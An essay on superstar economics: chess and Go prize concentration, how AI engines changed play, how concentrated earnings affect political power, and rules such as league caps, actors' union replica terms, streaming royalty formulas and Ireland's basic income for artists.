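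Kasparov's next title match, in 2000, had a fund of $2 million, an increase well above inflation. Later funds ranged from $1 million in 2006 to $2.8 million in 2010. FIDE, the international chess federation, put the fund at $2.5 million in 2024, and the match now under way in Geneva offers the same amount. Adjusted for inflation, that is less than the 1995 fund and less than half the 1990 fund.

Changes in sponsorship explain these swings better than computers do. Green recounts that the financier Jim Slater doubled the 1972 prize fund, and suggests that sponsors rushed in for the 1990 match because they had waited three years for one. A tournament series that Kasparov led in 1995 ended because it lost its sponsors.

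The two finalists now share the prize money fairly evenly. According to Kommersant's *Матч за титул чемпиона мира в Сингапуре* (2026), a player in the 2026 match earns $200,000 for each game he wins, and the two players split the rest equally. If one player wins three games and loses one, he gets $1.45 million and his opponent gets $1.05 million. If the match goes to a tie-break, they get $1.3 million and $1.2 million. The gap is larger between the loser and the player who just failed to qualify, who gets nothing from the match.

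### How the elite divide a year's prizes

The 20 chess players who won the most prize money in 2025 won $8.5 million between them, according to figures in Firstpost. Magnus Carlsen came first with $1,455,276, the tenth player won $349,955 and the twentieth won $166,143. Only 26 players won more than $100,000.

In 2022, Carlsen led with nearly $560,000, and 20 players won at least $100,000, according to World Chess' *The 3 grandmasters who made more than 500k in 2022*. Neither 2022 nor 2025 had a match for the open world title, so the two are reasonable to compare. Carlsen won at most 5.6 times as much as the twentieth player in 2022 and 8.8 times as much in 2025. But that increase may reflect one exceptional year for Carlsen. In a newer World Chess ranking, he had won $555,959 in 2026 up to 19 November, behind three other players, the top one with $666,229.

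Individual players' incomes also vary widely from year to year. Gukesh Dommaraju won the world title in 2024 and was that year's top earner, with more than $1.57 million (The Bridge, *Gukesh, Humpy among four Indians in 2024 highest chess earners list*, 2025). In 2025 he won $202,292 and ranked seventeenth. A single year's list therefore makes players' earnings look more unequal than they are over a career.

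Firstpost puts Alireza Firouzja's 2025 prize money at $455,047, while Logos Press' *Top 10 Highest-Paid Chess Players in 2025* puts it at $474,700. Because these totals differ, small year-to-year changes in concentration may not be real.

### Below the top 20

Winnings for players near 50th or 100th place are harder to find. In the 2025 figures, 17 players won more than $200,000 and 26 won more than $100,000. If the number of players kept rising by about half each time the threshold halved, the 50th-highest total would be about $34,000 and the 100th about $11,000. These estimates are extrapolated, and the biggest prizewinners aren't always the strongest players, but the estimates are consistent with what players say about their incomes.

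Shakhriyar Mamedyarov, who has won almost $1.8 million over his career, won $38,639 in 2025, according to Idman.Biz's *Chess.com ranks top prize money earners in chess history* (2026). That count includes only events with a prize fund above $10,000. Nikita Vitiugov, England's highest-rated player and one of the world's top 100, has effectively quit professional chess. According to World Chess, he told an interviewer that playing doesn't pay for anyone rated below 2700, especially in London.

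Vitiugov's rating was 2666 at the time. In World Chess' *MVL*, the French player Maxime Vachier-Lagrave recalls that he couldn't earn a secure income at 2680. He later joined the elite, and in 2025 he won $439,567. Under the standard rating formula, a player rated 2730 can expect to score only about 57% against one rated 2680. A small lead in strength can therefore determine whether someone makes a living from playing, as expected in a winner-take-all market.

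Chess prize money was already concentrated before the recent boom. In 2018, Carlsen won €745,211 and Anish Giri won €24,806, according to figures reproduced in The Chess Drum's *Can you make a living playing chess?* (2019). Giri was fourth in the world rankings by the time the figures appeared. Some players dispute the figures, which also exclude appearance fees, and those fees can be larger than prizes.

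### Income from sponsors, clubs, pupils and viewers

Sponsorship and appearance fees probably make players' total incomes more unequal than their prize money. World Chess reports that most sponsorship money goes to the top 20, and The Chess Drum notes that Carlsen earned many times his listed prize money in 2018.

Other players combine several kinds of work. According to *Making Money in Chess*, clubs were probably the main source of income for grandmasters just below the elite around 2010, paying them $5,000 to $20,000 to play in team competitions. Felix Blohberger, Austria's fifth-ranked player, says in *'Being A Chess Professional (In Europe) Sucks'* that he made around €30,000 in 2024. He plays, coaches, makes videos and helps a stronger grandmaster prepare for games. He thinks nobody outside the top 30 can live on playing alone.

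Teaching pays more steadily. Blohberger says American grandmasters rarely coach for less than $80, while some in eastern Europe charge €30. If those are hourly rates, a coach who teaches 25 hours a week for 50 weeks would take in $100,000 in the United States, about as much as the 26th-biggest prizewinner in the world, and €37,500 in eastern Europe. The difference depends on what local families can pay. The Russian grandmaster Sergey Karjakin, who once played for the world title, told Life.ru (*Миллионы — только для избранных*, 2026) that many players turn to coaching when they realise they won't reach the elite.

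Streaming could make a lower-ranked player rich, since a streamer can be popular without being one of the strongest players. This could happen even if most streamers earned as little as the typical creator on Patreon. Prize lists leave out streaming income, so they may badly understate what some players earn.

### Why prize money changed

Engines are probably not the main reason a few players take so much of the prize money. The title match already paid far more than other events before Deep Blue. By 2013, its two players were well ahead of everyone else in annual winnings, according to ChessBase's *Chess Cash Kings 2013*. The largest recent growth in online chess began in 2020, 23 years after Deep Blue's victory, and Averre attributes it to the pandemic, the Netflix series *The Queen's Gambit* and smartphones. Engines may have helped by showing casual viewers who is winning, but they already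 did that before 2020.

Elite players gained from new events with wealthy backers. Carlsen's largest prize of 2025 was $250,000 from the Esports World Cup in Riyadh. Levon Aronian's largest was $200,000, and he ranked high among the year's top prize winners because of a new series, the Freestyle Grand Slam. Caruana won $150,000 at the finals of the Grand Chess Tour, which offers $2 million in prizes for 2026, according to Grand Chess Tour's *Where The Winners Play* (2026). If a few sponsors withdrew, elite players' incomes could shrink quickly, as they did in the 1990s.

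Organisers also decide how widely to spread the money. The 2021 World Cup divided $1.8 million among 206 players, an average of about $8,700. Chess.com's weekly event for titled players offers $10,000, much of it in small prizes for groups such as women, seniors and under-16s (*Titled Tuesday Now Bigger Than Ever With $10,000 In Prizes Every Week*). A player who won one of its $250 prizes every week would make only $13,000 a year.

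### How AI changed the way people play

Engines could also affect pay by changing the skill gaps between players. The clearest evidence of any change in play comes from Go, because AlphaGo's victory gives researchers a precise date around which to compare games. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, examined 5.8 million moves by professional players between 1950 and 2021. For each move, they used the Go program KataGo to simulate 10,000 continuations, then compared the player's chance of winning after the actual move with the chance after the move the program rated best.

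The quality of professional Go play changed little for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016. Players also departed from known sequences of moves earlier in the game. Before AlphaGo, the first new move in a game tended to be 0.61 points worse than other moves on the researchers' quality index. Afterwards the gap was 0.09 points, because new moves had improved by 1.11 points and other moves by 0.60.

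The players did more than memorise the machines' moves. About 60% of their moves differed from KataGo's choice, and those moves improved too. So did moves after the twentieth, by which point 99% of games had reached a sequence nobody had played before. There was no comparison group of professionals without access to AI, so another change around 2016 could have contributed, though it would have had to happen at the same time and improve play in the same way.

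These results are averages, so they don't show whether strong players improved more than weak ones. Chess ratings can't easily show this either, because they measure results against other rated players. If everyone improved equally, ratings wouldn't need to change. Ratings can also drift without any change in skill. *Recent scientific research on chess skill and its development* (Howard, 2026) discusses this problem, known as rating inflation, along with the effects of computers. A better test would use an engine to score the moves of players at different levels before and after they gained access to strong engines.

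Even if engines did narrow the gaps between players, prizes might stay as unequal as before, because contests pay by rank. Suppose two players meet repeatedly for a first prize of $100,000 and a second prize of $20,000. If the stronger player wins 90% of the time, that player averages $92,000 per match and the weaker one averages $28,000. If engine training cuts the stronger player's win rate to 60%, the averages become $68,000 and $52,000. Their incomes become more equal over a career, but the winner of each match still gets five times as much as the loser.

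### Salaries and leagues in Go

Professional Go was organised differently from chess when AlphaGo arrived. In Japan, South Korea and China, professional associations control who may become a professional, and players can earn money from leagues and long-running sponsored tournaments. Salaries and match fees give middling players some income even if they don't finish near the top. Because entry is limited, thousands of hopeful amateurs are not counted as low-paid professionals, which affects any comparison between the two games of the share of earnings that goes to top players.

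Some Soviet chess players also had an income that didn't depend on large prizes, because the state supported them. Few other countries offered such support. Green notes that Mikhail Tal, who became world champion in 1960, lived mainly on a Soviet stipend as a journalist. The world title paid very little in that period, and Tigran Petrosian received only a $2,000 bonus for defending it in 1966.

AlphaGo's effect on Go players' pay depends partly on whether leagues and sponsors kept paying. Shin and colleagues measured play, not income, and better moves don't guarantee continued funding. To find out, one would need to compare what middle-ranked professionals received from salaries, leagues and prizes before and after 2016. If their pay stayed steady while prizes for the stars changed, that would suggest institutions can protect ordinary players. If league budgets fell, middle-ranked players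 might lose income first, since they have fewer sponsors of their own.

### How many people a contest can employ

Chess prizes would support few people even if players shared them equally. World Chess's new ranking covers 2,189 players in 442 tournaments. The top 20 won $8.5 million in 2025, which would give each of 2,189 people about $3,900, or 170 people $50,000 each. Players below the elite earn little mostly because there isn't much prize money, and partly because the top players win so much of it.

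A larger audience may not change this quickly. Chess.com's accounts grew almost eightfold after June 2020, but the number of people winning at least $100,000 rose only from 20 in 2022 to 26 in 2025. FIDE's new president, the billionaire Timur Turlov, hopes to turn chess into a multi-billion-dollar business. If chess took in $1 billion a year and half of that went to players in equal shares of $50,000, it would employ 10,000 players. Philippine outsourcing employs about 1.9 million people. Other games could also create jobs, but they would compete with chess for viewers' time, and few have had centuries to build a following, as chess has.

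Teaching has more room to grow, because each pupil needs some of a coach's time. One American club teaches 2,500 children a week, according to ChessBase's *The amazing story of Peter Giannatos and the Charlotte Chess Center* (2026). But a coach's job is less secure against machines than a champion's, because a child who mainly wants to improve could learn from software, while a computer can't replace either player in a contest between people. ChessBase already advertises its engine Fritz as a personal coach, on the same page as its article *The new Prize Money ranking* (2026). Whether families keep paying for human lessons will depend on how much they value the coach's company and encouragement.

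## What concentrated earnings mean for power

If earnings in most of the paid work left to humans were divided the way organisers divide chess prizes, the division would matter to everyone, because people get power as well as income from their work.

### Four ways that work gives people power

How much a strike hurts depends on what stops when workers refuse to work. In Restrepo's model, people end up doing only work that the economy can grow without, so a strike by every singer would stop concerts but not farms or power stations. A nurses' strike would do more harm. When a few people earn most of the money in an occupation, they usually hold most of its bargaining power too. For example, a promoter can replace a tour's backing singers but not its headliner.

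Workers also spend and donate what they earn. Suppose 10,000 people earn $50,000 each and give 1% of it to political causes, for a total of $5 million. If one person earned the whole $500 million and gave 1%, political causes would still receive $5 million, but that person would choose which ones without having to persuade anyone else.

Some work brings an audience, from the few dozen people a teacher reaches in a day to the millions a star reaches at once. In superstar markets, money and attention therefore tend to go to the same people.

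Finally, workers pay taxes, and a government that depends on those taxes has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. Suppose a million people pay equal taxes. If one of them moves abroad, the government loses 0.0001% of its revenue. If 100 stars pay half of all taxes, losing one star costs it 0.5%, or 5,000 times as much. It will then listen carefully to the stars and have less financial reason to listen to everybody else. If most of the revenue comes from AI companies, it will listen to them. Oil states have a similar problem, although Norway's example suggests that good institutions can prevent the worst of it.

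The right to vote doesn't depend on having a job, so people in a democracy who lost all four kinds of power would still have some through their vote.

### When a few entertainers hold up the labour share

Trammell is interested in the labour share partly because of what it implies for influence over the future. In his Forethought essay, he describes two ways the share could stay above zero without changing those implications much. It could settle at a very low level, say below 5%, or it could stay substantial only because of the earnings of a few top entertainers, while everyone else's wages kept shrinking as a fraction of the economy.

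For example, suppose labour receives 30% of national income and star entertainers receive 28 of those 30 percentage points. Everyone else's wages then come to 2% of national income, the same as in an economy with no stars and a labour share of 2%. Most workers would have the same small fraction of national income to spend on campaigns or strike funds in either economy, even though the official labour share would be 30% in one and 2% in the other.

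A small fraction of a huge economy could still provide a good living, but politics is partly a contest. Trammell includes marketing, legal services and political persuasion among the goods whose value depends on how much one's rivals buy. If nurses' political donations doubled from $10 million to $20 million while those of AI owners rose from $10 million to $100 million, the nurses' share of the total would fall from a half to a sixth. Their smaller share would matter less if voters stopped responding after enough advertisements. Trammell allows that extra spending on lawsuits may likewise achieve nothing once both sides have good lawyers.

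In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, a reply to Trammell and Patel's *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) doubts that the labour share will get anywhere near zero. He argues that it reaches zero only if machines are perfect substitutes for people in everything, or if capital keeps growing faster than labour forever. Investors add machines only while the next one earns enough to cover its loss of value and reward them for waiting. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value a year, mostly because better hardware replaces it, and savers want 3%, the next machine must earn 33% a year. If returns start at 50% and fall to 33% as machines accumulate, investors stop adding to the stock, and the labour share settles somewhere above zero. It goes to zero only if returns stay above 33% however many machines there are.

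This is a good reply to anyone who treats a zero labour share as inevitable. The present share is also far from zero, at about 53% in the United States according to the economist Brent Neiman, though that is the lowest on record and down from about 65% after the Second World War. But Albrecht accepts that capital's share could reach 70% or 80%, and he uses the split between labour and capital as a stand-in for inequality, a simplification he says he would like to drop. His argument therefore doesn't address the case of the few entertainers, since a labour share of 25% could support either a broad class of nurses and teachers or a few hundred stars.

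### Whether people without capital could still rise

The writer Rudolf Laine argues that AI able to replace most labour would make capital matter more than ever. Talent is currently hard to buy because investors often can't tell who is brilliant, there are few such people to hire, and many of them care more about their own projects than about a salary. Laine's example is SpaceX, which overtook Blue Origin, a rival rocket company that started earlier and had Jeff Bezos's fortune behind it. Once AI can do the work, anyone with enough money can run as many copies of the best AI worker as they like, and the copies will work on whatever the owner chooses.

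That would close several routes by which people without money have risen. An investor could start hundreds of AI-run companies without looking for a founder. Scientists would struggle to discover anything before AI did, and a new political philosophy might go unnoticed among thousands that AI had written. Laine thinks politics would change least, because voters probably want a human to represent them. Outside politics, a person's position would depend mainly on what their family owned when AI arrived.

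For two centuries, states have needed educated workers and willing soldiers to be rich and strong, so they have had reasons to treat people well. If machines did both jobs, Laine expects that people would have to rely on the goodwill of governments or on institutions set up while governments still needed people. He considers democracy the best of these protections, but notes that only about 13% of the world's population lives in a liberal democracy.

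Laine worries that even if AI makes everyone comfortable, society would stop changing and most people would have no say in it. He accepts that material comfort may not be the problem. Many people go further and say that if everyone is comfortable, it won't matter who has more money.

Others reply that rich organisations often lose to poorer ones. Google invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and had far more money than OpenAI or Anthropic, yet both overtook it. This is good evidence about the present but weaker evidence about the future, because the smaller companies won by attracting talented people, and Laine's argument is about what happens when money can buy talent. The historical reply, that new technology has repeatedly brought down elites thought to be permanent, has a similar weakness, because most of those technologies still needed large numbers of workers.

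People without capital could still become famous as singers, actors or athletes. If audiences insist on human performers, investors can't replace a star with an AI. Fame may then be one of the few ways left for a poor person to become rich, but very few people would manage it. On Spotify, only about one in 8,700 of those who had uploaded music generated at least $1 million in 2025. Children whose families can pay for years of training and promotion also have better odds.

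### What stars have done with their audiences

Oprah Winfrey, then the best-known talk-show host in the United States, endorsed Barack Obama in the 2008 Democratic presidential primary. The economists Craig Garthwaite and Timothy Moore compared counties where her magazine and the books she recommended sold well with counties where they didn't. They estimated that her endorsement won him about a million votes, with a plausible range from 420,000 to 1.6 million. By most counts, that was more than the margin between the two leading candidates.

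Winfrey had unusual advantages. She had never endorsed a presidential candidate before, and voters can switch candidates easily in a primary because all the candidates belong to the same party. When Taylor Swift endorsed Kamala Harris in September 2024, about 406,000 people followed her link to a government voter-registration site within a day. But Harris lost, clicking a link takes much less commitment than voting, and some of those people would have registered anyway.

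A star can also use an audience to win office. Ukrainian voters elected the comedian Volodymyr Zelensky president in 2019, after he played a president on television. Such cases are rare, but they support Laine's view that politics would stay more open than business.

Stars have sometimes used their position to help other performers. In June 2015, Apple planned to pay musicians nothing during the free three-month trial of its new streaming service. Independent record labels had already objected when Taylor Swift published an open letter saying she would withhold her latest album. Apple changed its policy the same day, for unknown musicians as well as famous ones.

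In 2023, Hollywood's film and television actors struck for 118 days, partly over the use of digital replicas. Stars stopped filming and promoting their films, and the cast of *Oppenheimer* walked out of its London premiere. George Clooney and other well-paid actors offered to pay higher union dues, worth more than $150 million over three years. The union's president replied that the offer wouldn't affect the contract the actors were striking over. The final agreement required studios to get performers' consent for digital replicas and to pay for them. It's impossible to say how much the stars contributed, since the union represented about 160,000 people and Hollywood's writers were on strike for much of the same period.

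The strike worked because studios couldn't make the films without actors. Replicas would weaken the threat of a strike. If a studio already has the right to use a star's replica in its next five films, it can keep filming when she stops work. Concentrated earnings could make strikes harder for ordinary actors too, since a studio would only need an agreement with a few stars to keep its most valuable productions going.

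### Who controls the audience

Most stars reach their audience through companies they don't control, and those companies can cut off their access. In January 2021, Twitter removed the account of Donald Trump, a former television star who was then president of the United States and had about 88 million followers. Few people have had a larger audience or given a company more reason to treat them carefully. Elon Musk restored the account in November 2022, the month after he bought Twitter for $44 billion.

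Losing a platform doesn't always end a public career, as Trump's return to the presidency in 2025 shows. But he had more alternatives than a singer with 40,000 followers does. He could appear on television and at rallies, and he had started his own platform.

Platforms can also negotiate with stars separately. In early 2024 Universal Music, the world's largest record company, withdrew its artists' songs from the video app TikTok in a dispute over pay and AI. Swift, who owns her recent recordings, had songs back on the app in April, shortly before her new album and weeks before Universal reached an agreement that let less famous artists return. The most popular performers have the most power to resist a platform, but they can also get the best terms by settling alone.

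Stars may not want to resist, because as they become richer, their interests may come to resemble those of the people they are supposed to counterbalance. *Forbes* counts 22 celebrity billionaires. According to The Nightly's *Forbes billionaires list 2026* (2026), celebrities join that group by owning things, not just by working for a fee. Steven Spielberg, the richest at $7.1 billion, has taken a percentage of box-office receipts and part-owns a production company. A performer who puts her earnings into technology shares will gain when those companies do.

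### How stars' incomes compare with technology profits

Even if the stars did act together, they would have much less money. The table uses pay estimates reported in Sportico's *100 Highest-Paid Athletes in the World* (2026), Channels TV's *Forbes releases list of highest paid musicians of 2025* (2025), Tubefilter's *Forbes' latest top 50 creators list has arrived* (2026) and Refresher's *Here Are the Top 10 Highest-Paid Actors and Actresses of 2025* (2026). The last row shows only three months of after-tax profit for the chipmaker NVIDIA.

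| Who earned it | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| 100 highest-paid athletes | $6.05 billion | 2025 |
| 25 highest-paid musicians | $1.9 billion | 2025 |
| 50 top online creators | $1.02 billion | One year, 2026 list |
| 20 highest-paid actors | $0.59 billion | 2025 |
| All four groups | $9.56 billion | One year |
| NVIDIA | $65.3 billion | Three months to 25 October 2026 |

NVIDIA made as much profit in about 13 days as all four groups of stars earn in a year. At that rate, its annual profit would be $261 billion, 27 times the stars' combined annual pay. That profit would also exceed the total wages of everyone who works in arts, entertainment and recreation in the United States, which are less than 0.6% of output, or under about $190 billion. The stars would need to save all their pay for more than four and a half years to buy Twitter at the price Musk paid.

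A company's profit isn't one person's income. NVIDIA has millions of direct and indirect shareholders, including people saving for a pension, and it paid out only $28.1 billion of the quarter's profit in dividends and share buybacks. Comparing individual fortunes avoids this problem. The 22 celebrity billionaires are worth $48.1 billion together, according to Hypebeast's *Steven Spielberg Is 2026’s Richest Celebrity Billionaire* (2026). The economist Gabriel Zucman estimates that 19 American households added $1.8 trillion to their wealth in two years, a figure that New Savanna's *How long can democracy withstand the assault of AI?* (2026) quotes from The New York Times. At that average rate, the 19 households gained as much as the celebrities' combined fortune about every 20 days. Much of this gain depends on share prices and could disappear if they fell.

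### Whether richer people get the policies they want

Money matters for power only if people can turn it into influence. The best-known evidence comes from the political scientist Martin Gilens, who collected opinion polls on 1,779 proposed changes to US policy between 1981 and 2002. He estimated how many people at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of income supported each change, then checked whether it happened within four years. Proposals with more support from any of these groups were more likely to be adopted, though the relationship was stronger at the 90th percentile than at the 10th. But rich and poor often wanted the same things. On proposals where the groups differed by more than ten percentage points, the views of people with low and middle incomes seemed to make almost no difference. In 2014, Gilens and Benjamin Page used a statistical model to separate the groups' influence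 and reached a similar conclusion.

Peter Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, argues that looking only at the disagreements created a statistical illusion called Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern within each of two groups disappears when a researcher combines them. Here is an invented example with four proposals:

| Proposal | Support among the poor | Support among the rich | Chance of adoption |
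|---|---|---|---|
| A, which the rich like more | 30% | 50% | 30% |
| B, which the rich like more | 50% | 70% | 40% |
| C, which the rich like less | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| D, which the rich like less | 70% | 50% | 30% |

B has more support among the poor than A and a better chance of adoption, and the same is true of D compared with C. Across all four, though, support among the poor seems irrelevant, because the average chance of adoption is 30% whether 30%, 50% or 70% of the poor are in favour. Support among the rich still appears to matter, because the chance of adoption rises with it from 20% to 40%.

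The example doesn't prove that lawmakers listen to the poor, because the two groups' support rises together within each pair, and the same numbers would appear if lawmakers listened only to the rich. Enns concludes that Gilens's data can't show whether policy responds more to one income group than another. But he does find that policy reflects the preferences of the public as a whole, even after accounting for interest groups.

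In *Testing Inferences about American Politics* (2015), Omar Bashir criticised Gilens and Page's model on similar grounds, using a simulation to argue that it tends to underestimate the influence of middle-income people. Gilens and Page disputed the simulation in a published reply. In *When do the Rich Win?*, Branham, Soroka and Wlezien took the simpler approach of counting who got their way. Majorities of the rich and the middle disagreed on only 185 of the 1,779 proposals, and the rich won 53% of those disagreements.

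That is a small advantage, but none of these studies covers anyone as rich as a film star. A family at the 90th percentile earned about $155,000 in 2022, which Enns compares to the combined income of two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California. Gilens and Page suspected that much of the influence they found belonged to multimillionaires and billionaires. Their data can't test that, because the preferences of people at the 90th percentile are almost the same as those of people in the middle, with a correlation of 0.94.

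Evidence about the very rich consists mostly of individual cases. One is Elon Musk, whose wealth bought him remarkable but not lasting access to government. He spent roughly $290 million on the 2024 US elections, nearly as much as MrBeast, the highest-paid online creator, earns in a year. In a 2025 primer on the Stone Center's website, the economist Paul Krugman wrote that Musk for a time had more power over the running of the US government than anyone except Trump, but had since fallen out of favour.

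### Which concentration matters more

In *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy* (2026), Krugman expects the AI boom to slow wage growth without causing mass unemployment, because money that would have gone into houses and factories now goes into data centres, which employ few people. He argues that this shifts income from workers to owners of capital and, because so few people own much capital, increases the financial and political dominance of the very rich. In *AI in an Age of Oligarchy* (2026), he argues that AI would have been less harmful in the 1950s, when taxes were more progressive and wealth was less concentrated. He also allows that AI could provoke a backlash against the very rich.

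Part of Krugman's argument rests on the link between wealth and policy, which researchers have not measured well for the richest people. But owners of capital also have power that doesn't depend on donations. Trammell and Patel point out that highly concentrated ownership of capital could concentrate political and military power even when capital's share of income is modest. The owner of a platform can change what its users see, which a singer with the same income cannot do, and the owner of an AI system that runs a power grid or an army could do far more.

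For most people, then, concentrated ownership of AI and platforms looks like the greater danger. This assumes that a small group will control the machines, that governments will let it use them largely as it likes, and that human performance will remain a modest part of the economy. Income shares depend heavily on the first assumption. In the earlier example, labour receives 20% of national income and the top 1% of performers receive 6%. If the richest 1% of the population own 30% of the capital, they receive 24% of national income from it, four times what the stars receive. If everyone owned an equal amount of capital, the richest 1% would get only 0.8% from it. The stars would then be the most powerful earners in the country, with both money and an audience.

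Even if everyone owned an equal share of the platforms, the people who managed them could decide which stars the audience saw. Everyone would receive dividends, but control would spread only if the owners could replace the managers.

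## Rules that could spread the rewards

Pay in most occupations depends partly on rules. Chess organisers, for example, decide how much of a prize fund goes to the loser. Taxes on high incomes and pay limits in sports leagues can reduce the winners' share, while union pay minimums and income support mainly help people who don't win. Changes to the formulas that streaming services use to pay musicians mostly move money between groups of musicians.

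### Sports leagues

Teams in the NFL, the top American football league, sell their national television rights together and divide the money equally. The Green Bay Packers play in a city of about 107,000 people, yet they received $432.6 million in national revenue in the year to March 2025. The league's 2020 agreement with its players' union also guarantees players at least 48% of revenue, limits what each team can spend on them and sets minimum salaries. The spending limit was $279.2 million a team in 2025, or about $5.3 million for each player on a 53-player roster. A first-year player who spends the whole 2026 season on the roster earns at least $885,000.

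These rules keep the lowest salaries high without making pay equal. The quarterback Dak Prescott's contract averages $60 million a year, about 68 times the minimum for a first-year player. The National Basketball Association (NBA) goes further by limiting individual salaries. In the 1997–98 season, before that limit, Michael Jordan earned about $33 million, more than the league's nominal limit of $26.9 million on a whole team's salaries.

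A cap on individual pay helps other players only if the players as a group are guaranteed a share of revenue, as in the NBA. Suppose a team has to spend $150 million on 15 players and its star could command $80 million. If the league caps the star's pay at $50 million, the other 14 players' average pay rises from $5 million to $7.1 million. Without the guarantee, the team's owner could keep the $30 million.

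Revenue sharing between teams can lower players' pay. If a new player would bring in another $10 million and the team keeps all of it, the team will bid up to $10 million for him. If it has to give 40% to the other teams, it will bid no more than $6 million.

Minimum pay can also reduce the number of jobs. Baseball's minor-league players won their first union contract in 2023, and the lowest salary rose from $4,800 a year to $19,800. In return, the union let each major-league club cut the number of minor-league players it employs in the United States from 180 to 165.

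Leagues can enforce such rules because a team needs opponents, and nearly all the good ones belong to the league. But a singer doesn't need her rivals' permission to perform, and an agreement among concert promoters to limit singers' fees would probably break competition law.

### Union terms for AI replicas

American actors have a union, SAG-AFTRA, that negotiates minimum terms with the studios. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan* describes the film and television contract that members approved in 2026. The contract raises minimum pay by 3% a year. Studios need a business reason to scan an actor for a replica, and can't use a replica to replace an actor who is on strike. This ban preserves some of the bargaining power that actors would lose if studios could use replicas of them during a strike.

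The contract also covers synthetic performers, which AI creates without copying a particular person. According to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*, a producer who wants to use one must show that it would add "significant additional value" compared with both a union actor and a replica of one. The two sides didn't define that phrase, so the protection will depend on how hard the union bargains in each case.

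The union's 2025 contract for commercials requires producers to pay actors for using their digital replicas. ILN IP Insider's *New SAG-AFTRA Commercials Contract Is Now in Effect* (2025) explains that a producer needs an actor's written consent for a reasonably specific use of the replica, and further consent for any other use. For each commercial, the actor receives at least 1.5 times the minimum session fee, the basic payment for a day's filming, plus the usual fees for showing the commercial. If a synthetic performer appears alongside a human actor, the producer owes 1.5 session fees plus pension and health contributions, according to DLA Piper (2025).

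These terms ensure that actors earn something from their copies, but they don't spread the work. If an advertiser uses one actor's replica in 20 commercials, that actor receives at least 30 session fees and 19 others may get nothing. The extra half fee per commercial gives the advertiser some reason to hire different people, but the advertiser may save more than that by not filming. Stars already charge far more than the minimum, so they benefit mainly from the right to refuse. That right may be of little use to an unknown actor who fears losing the part.

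Another term does spread money, by making studios pay into a fund that supports actors in streaming productions more widely. A studio owes the payment when at least 20% of a streaming service's subscribers watch its film or programme. The payment is now 35% of the residuals (fees for reusing a performance) that the studio owes the hit's own actors, up from 25%. Those actors keep their residuals, and actors in less successful productions gain. Studios bear the cost and could respond by making fewer programmes or hiring outside the union.

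### How streaming services divide subscriptions

Most music streaming services pool subscription money and divide it according to each artist's share of total plays. Under a user-centred formula, a service would instead divide each subscriber's money among the artists that subscriber plays.

Suppose Ana and Ben each pay $10 a month, all of which goes to artists. Ana plays a pop star 90 times and Ben plays a folk singer 10 times. If the money is pooled and divided by plays, the star receives $18 and the folk singer $2. With the user-centred formula, they receive $10 each. But if Ana had played the folk singer and Ben the star, switching from the pool to the user-centred formula would have cost the folk singer $8. The user-centred formula favours artists whose fans play less music, whether or not those artists are famous.

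In 2021, France's Centre national de la musique, a public body, estimated what would happen if Spotify and Deezer changed royalty formulas in France. The ten most-played artists would lose about 17% of their royalties, while artists ranked below 10,000th would gain about 5% on average, worth at most a few euros a year each. Among genres, classical music would gain 24% and rap would lose 21%. The estimate assumes that people would listen as before.

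The user-centred formula would therefore reduce the stars' share somewhat, but it wouldn't let many more musicians earn a living. It would also limit fraud, because a fake account that plays one track all day could direct only its own subscription to that track, whereas under a pooled system it can take money from other people's subscriptions.

Other changes have moved money away from the smallest artists. Since 2024, Spotify has paid no recording royalties on tracks with fewer than 1,000 plays in the previous year. It said these tracks had received about 0.5% of the royalty pool, usually in amounts too small for the artist to withdraw. Few artists lost meaningful income, but the money went to more popular musicians.

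### Paying publishers for AI answers

AI companies face a similar choice when they pay for the information in their answers. In *Paying for Information, Not for Clicks*, Mobius, Braghieri and colleagues (2026) tested several payment formulas on 1,974 answers about the war between the United States and Iran. They used a language model to split news articles into individual facts and comments, and recorded which publishers had carried each one and when. On average, 22.4 publishers had carried each fact or comment that an answer used.

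Under an equal split, those publishers share the payment. Under a first-publication rule, whoever published first receives all of it. A third rule pays publishers for material an answer would otherwise lack, so the money goes mostly to exclusive material. The table shows how each rule would divide the same pool among 1,103 publishers.

| | Equal split | First publication | Exclusive material |
|---|---|---|---|
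| Gini coefficient | 0.748 | 0.885 | 0.844 |
| Share of the top 10 publishers | 23.2% | 34.6% | 33.4% |
| Share of the top 50 publishers | 50.1% | 68.5% | 63.9% |
| Publishers who receive nothing | 0% | 34.6% | 12.3% |

Payments are unequal even under the equal split, because some publishers carry far more facts than others. The equal split also pays an outlet that copies a story as much for it as the outlet that sent a reporter. Well-established news organisations receive 42% of the pool under the equal split and 46% to 50% under the first-publication rule, so rewarding original work conflicts with spreading income. Mobius and colleagues also note that a third of publishers would have no reason to join a market that pays them nothing.

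However, publishing first isn't the same as doing original work. Two reporters may discover the same fact independently, and many articles carry a date but no time. One specialised website rose from 95th place under the equal split to fourth under the first-publication rule, probably because its articles had misleadingly early timestamps. The study involved no real payments, and other news stories may have fewer copies. But musicians and other creators would probably face the same trade-off if a platform paid only whoever did something first.

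### Ireland's basic income for artists

Governments can also leave the market's rewards alone and support the people who earn little. *Update on Ireland's Basic Income for the Arts* (Baker, 2026) describes a trial in which 2,000 artists and other arts workers received €325 a week (€16,900 a year) from August 2022 to February 2026. The government chose them at random from more than 8,200 eligible applicants, and they included 584 musicians and 707 visual artists, according to the Government of Ireland's *Groundbreaking Basic Income for the Arts pilot scheme grants awarded*. A control group of about 1,000 received only a small payment for taking part.

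After two years, recipients were spending 11 more hours a week on their art than the control group and 3.5 fewer hours on other work. They had also made 3.9 more works in the previous six months, as Novara Media's *Ireland’s Basic Income for Artists Has Been a Runaway Success* (2025) reports. The Government of Ireland's *Basic Income for the Arts* adds that they had less depression and anxiety and could more easily afford necessities. Both groups reported their own results in surveys, so some recipients may have overstated the benefits of a scheme they wanted to keep. Still, recipients were chosen by lottery, so the groups probably didn't differ much beforehand.

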